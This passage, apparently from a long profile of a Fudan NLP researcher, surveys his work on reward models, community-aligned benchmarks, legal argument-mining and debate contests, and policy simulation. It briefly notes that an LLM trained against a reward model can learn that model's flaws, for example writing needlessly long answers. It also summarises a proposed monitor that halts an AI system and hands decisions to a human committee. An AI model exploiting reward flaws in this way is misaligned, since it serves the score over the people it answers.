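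*Too Human to Model* (2025) argues against making the agents so realistic in the first place, because realism puts a simulation's validity and explanatory value at risk even if researchers solve all the technical problems. The bounded confidence formula is crude, but anyone can see why it moved a user's opinion from 0.20 to 0.22, whereas it is much harder to tell why an LLM agent's opinion changed.

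### Reward models

The group's work on value alignment began with reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score answers. Annotators usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model, typically an LLM adapted to output a single number, gives each answer a score, r. The difference between the scores becomes a prediction of which answer people will prefer:

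P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer A. Training then widens the gap a little if the annotators preferred A, or narrows it by a larger amount if they preferred B, because the prediction was further from the truth. Developers then use the reward model to train an LLM, rewarding it for answers that score well. The LLM can learn the reward model's mistakes. For example, if annotators tended to choose longer answers regardless of quality, the LLM may learn to write needlessly long answers.

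Two papers from 2024 tried to improve the scores. *ALaRM* addresses scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on tasks that people find hard to judge. It uses a hierarchy of rewards, an idea from older research that split a long task into simpler ones. *ALaRM* instead looks for simpler aspects of an answer to evaluate. For example, someone who can't say which of two long translations is better overall may still be able to say which has fewer grammatical errors.

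In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) changed how the reward model is trained. Ordinary training corrects only the score for a whole answer. They also constrained the probabilities that the model assigns to individual tokens, so that training guides both the model's internal representation of which text is preferable and the last layer, which converts that representation into a score. They reported that the method was effective on five datasets.

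### Communities and individuals

A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices produces one standard, which may suit some groups badly. Fitting a separate model to each person would avoid this but would require a lot of data about each of them. Aligning a model with a community is a compromise. The model learns what a group tends to prefer, and people in different groups can get different answers.

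*CommunityBench* (2026) tests this ability with 12,149 examples from 6,919 communities, dating from December 2020 to September 2025. It has four tasks and an average of four options per question. The models tested range from small open ones to DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-4o and Grok-4 for reference. The test averages fewer than two examples per community, so it can measure a model's general ability to adapt but provides little evidence of how well the model serves any one group.

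The benchmark also measures disagreement within communities, using entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 2 when people split evenly among four. The average was 1.54, so a model that always gave a community its most popular answer would often disappoint many of its members. Population fidelity is useful for value alignment because a model that can predict the whole spread of opinion in a group has a better chance of serving the minority as well.

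When a model adapts to individuals, information about a user can also distort its answers to factual questions. A user's love of astrology might be a good reason to choose certain examples when explaining the planets, but it should not change the facts. *PersonaDual* (2026) presents a model that learns when to use personalised reasoning and when to ignore the profile. Hand-designed prompts and rules did this badly. When the profile did not fit the question, two such approaches still chose personalised reasoning for 62% and 34% of factual questions. When the profile did fit, PersonaDual used it to reach a factual accuracy 2.8% higher than the best result without personalisation.

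## Service to the field and public statements

By March 2021, Wei was vice director of the Youth Working Committee of the Chinese Information Processing Society of China, according to his profile at Fudan's Research Institute of Intelligent Complex Systems. The society is a national academic body for language computing. He had published more than 80 papers at leading conferences by then, according to the same profile.

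A profile of Wei on an aggregator website lists later posts as a senior area chair at ACL 2023, EMNLP 2024, NAACL 2025 and AACL 2025, all international NLP conferences, and as programme chair and proceedings editor of NLPCC 2024, the China Computer Federation's NLP conference. These entries are less certain than Fudan's because aggregators can confuse people with the same name. A senior area chair is responsible for the papers on one subject and recommends which to accept. Reviewers report to area chairs, who report to the senior area chair. Programme chairs make the selection for the whole conference.

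Wei has also helped to organise shared tasks. The organisers define a problem, build the data and choose a scoring method, and other researchers can keep using the data after the contest ends.

### Matching arguments in court

The Chinese AI and Law Challenge (CAIL) is a series of shared tasks that began in 2018 with predicting judgments. In 2020 Wei and his colleagues added a track on argument mining, the search for claims and reasons in text. The track grew out of his group's work on matching arguments with their replies in online debates. Judges do similar matching, since a verdict depends on knowing which of the defence's statements answers which of the plaintiff's.

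*Overview of the CAIL 2023 Argument Mining Track* by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reports on a later round and lists Wei and Yun Song, his regular co-author on legal papers, as corresponding authors. Programs had to find pairs of "interacting" arguments, one from each side about the same subject. In one example, the plaintiff says that the defendant rarely did housework or cooked, and the defence replies that she had always looked after her parents-in-law and children while helping to run a bathhouse. The two statements share hardly any words, so a program can't match them by vocabulary alone.

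Interacting arguments can also partly agree. In another case, the plaintiff says the defendants borrowed 30,000 yuan to plant an orchard. The defence accepts there was a loan but says the plaintiff kept back 3,000 yuan when handing over the money.

The 2020 contest had 4,476 pairs from 1,069 judgment documents. By 2023 the organisers had 20,009 pairs from 3,620 documents and had increased the number of case types from five to 13. Maritime disputes had been the only specific type of civil case, and they added divorces, loans, sales contracts and personal injuries.

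Law students annotated the new cases, two to a document, and a law professor settled their differences. The students' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The answer key therefore depends heavily on the professor's judgment, and some of the pairs counted as program errors may be ones on which two trained people would also disagree.

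The contest had two stages. In the first, a program received one of the plaintiff's arguments and five from the defence, and had to choose the one that interacted with it. In the second, it received a whole judgment document and had to find every pair. This was much harder, because only about 9% of the possible pairings were real ones. A program that always answered "no pair" would have been right about 91% of the time without finding anything, so the organisers used the F1 score for this stage:

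F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

A program that proposes ten pairs, gets five right and misses five others scores 10 / (10 + 5 + 5) = 0.5. Some second-stage cases came with trial recordings. The organisers scored these separately and counted them for 20% of the second-stage score, with the ordinary cases making up the other 80%. The final ranking weighted the first stage at 30% and the second at 70%.

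Thirty-five teams entered the first stage. Of these, 28 beat the organisers' baseline and qualified for the second stage, where 10 submitted valid programs. The winner, DUT-large, combined the predictions of several fine-tuned language models. The third-placed team, zyy, fine-tuned Qwen-14B, a Chinese LLM.

| Entry | Choosing from five (accuracy) | Finding pairs, ordinary cases (F1) | Finding pairs, cases with recordings (F1) | Second-stage score |
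|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUT-large | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| zyy | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DUT-large's final score was 0.56. Random guessing would have scored 0.20 in the first stage, so all the programs had learned something about matching arguments with replies. Finding the pairs in a full document, as the second stage required, was harder. Only six of the ten teams beat the baseline, and an F1 of 0.50 is too low for a judge to rely on. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that even this stage was simpler than what a real trial would require.

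The organisers had hoped to learn whether hearing the trial helps. They prepared 146 recordings, averaging 50 minutes each, with transcripts that identified the speakers, but none of the seven prize-winning teams used them, so the question went unanswered. The cases with recordings were of different types from the rest, and zyy's score fell less on them than the other leading teams' scores did. The organisers took this as a sign that LLMs handle unfamiliar types of case better. The evidence is weak because it comes from one team, and the LLM was a 2023 model much weaker than current ones.

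### Writing arguments

The AI-Debater 2023 contest moved from finding arguments to producing them. Fudan sponsored it as part of a Chinese conference on affective computing, the use of computers to study emotion and opinion. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Overview of AI-Debater 2023* that 32 teams registered and the organisers received 11 successful submissions. Wei was again a corresponding author.

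In the first track, a program received a topic and an argument and had to write one sentence refuting the argument. The data came from Change My View, the forum Wei had studied in Dallas. Annotators picked out sentences in the replies that countered the original post, which gave 10,000 examples for training and 4,000 for testing. One team included a typical example in its prompt. The argument is that ideas in physics are much easier to test. The reply accepts that physics involves testing but denies, without giving a reason, that testing is much easier than in other fields.

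The second track was in Chinese and required a program to write five separate arguments for a given claim. The organisers took their material from nearly 700 debating competitions held between 2007 and 2021. They transcribed the debates with speech recognition and checked the transcripts by hand. The training set had 3,455 arguments for 33 claims, and the test set had 930 arguments for 41 claims.

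The team HITSZ-HLT won both tracks. It scored 25.2 out of 100 in the first, against 14.3 for the baseline, and 16.7 in the second, against 10.1. For the first track, it added 6,171 counter-arguments written by ChatGPT and 9,987 examples from Kialo, a debating website, to its training data. The human arguments from Kialo helped more than ChatGPT's.

These scores are hard to interpret because the contest used ROUGE-L. This measure is based on the longest sequence of words that a program's answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order but with gaps allowed. It doesn't measure the quality of an argument, so a strong argument that none of the human debaters had thought of would score badly.

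One competing team showed how serious this problem was by searching for the text that would score best against the debaters' own arguments. One claim was that being labelled "Buddha-like", Chinese slang for a laid-back attitude, does young people more good than harm. The best-scoring real argument only restated the claim and said thank you, and it scored 0.209. A string meaning roughly "We are Buddha-like, yes, yes" scored 0.242. The contest produced useful data for other researchers, but its rankings are weak evidence about which program argued best.

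### Simulation as a policy tool

Wei gave a talk on LLM agents at Fudan in February 2025 and a keynote at Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics in May 2026. In 2026 he also led the chapter on social simulation in Fudan's *Blue Book*, an annual report on AI in the social sciences and humanities. He wrote the chapter with Liu Bao and the visual analytics researcher Siming Chen. *Reclaiming the Value of Deep Thinking*, the English abstract edition edited by Chen and Wu (2026), summarises the argument.

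Wei and his co-authors begin the chapter by noting that surveys and statistics are good at describing patterns after the event but worse at showing how a situation develops as people react to one another. They think simulations with LLM agents can fill this gap by providing a "digital experimental arena", where researchers could run a social process, change one thing and run it again to explore what might have happened under a different policy.

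Their first example is SocioVerse, the lab's framework for simulating populations. They say that a simulation has to match the real world in its environment, its mix of people, and how those people interact and behave. A mismatch in any one can spoil the result. A simulated electorate with the right mix of voters would still be misleading if the agents had heard none of the campaign news.

The second example, ProcureGym, is a platform for situations with fixed rules and competing interests. It treats policy as a Markov game, in which several players each choose an action, and the current state and those actions determine the players' rewards and the probability of each possible next state. An official could change a rule, such as how a purchasing scheme chooses its suppliers, and see how the players' strategies shift. The chapter presents this as a way to replace judgments based on experience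 with "verifiable mechanism experiments".

The third example combines simulated social media with visual displays. An analyst watches how a message spreads among the agents, intervenes, and runs the simulation again.

The chapter in Chen and Wu's *Reclaiming the Value of Thinking* (2026), the abstract edition in Chinese, describes a broader ambition of moving social governance from decisions based on experience to decisions based jointly on data and models.

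This goes well beyond what the lab has demonstrated. None of SocioVerse's published tests compared a prediction about a policy change with what then happened. A Markov game lets anyone verify what follows from a set of assumptions about the players, but it can't settle the matter by itself because real suppliers or voters may not fit those assumptions.

Wei and his co-authors say that simulations must match several sources of data as well as observed behaviour before governments rely on them. They also say that the builders must explain the results, disclose how uncertain they are, follow ethical and privacy rules, and keep records that others can audit. Disclosing uncertainty may be the most useful condition in practice, because an official who reads that a policy will raise support by three points should also know whether the simulation is usually off by four.

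Other contributors to the book raise related concerns. In their chapter on computational social science, Zhou Baohua and two doctoral students name external validity, or whether a result holds outside the experiment, as one of the main obstacles for experiments on simulated people. Zheng Lei's chapter on public administration warns that a system meant to assist officials can end up making the decisions in practice, because people defer to automated advice and organisations come to depend on it. Wei's conditions mostly concern the quality of the simulation, but even a very good simulation could lead to this problem.

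### The superintelligence report

Wei also had a small role in a Fudan report on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI"; Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists him as an adviser, apparently one of two science advisers alongside Angelo Cangelosi, a robotics researcher at Manchester. Wei is not one of the report's writers, and it attributes no opinion to him.

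The writers, led by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng, argue that superintelligence would change how people live and relate to one another, so lists of separate risks are not enough. They want humans and AI systems to live under a contract that both can revise. Their proposal includes a monitor that compares how well an AI system and a reference model predict incoming text. If the system falls too far behind, a second program looks for rules that conflict, such as a duty to break down a door to save someone and a duty to protect property. If the program can't reconcile them, the AI system must stop and leave the decision to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.

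Poor prediction is a doubtful sign of a moral dilemma, since an unfamiliar dialect could also cause it. The report also proposes giving a superintelligence the same voting weight as a human when the contract is revised, which is hard to reconcile with letting a human committee make the final decision. Yang and colleagues describe their approach as a move from one-way alignment to a two-way agreement. Wei's own research on reward models is one-way alignment, in which only the model adapts, so his being listed as an adviser is not evidence that he shares the report's view of how to handle superintelligence.
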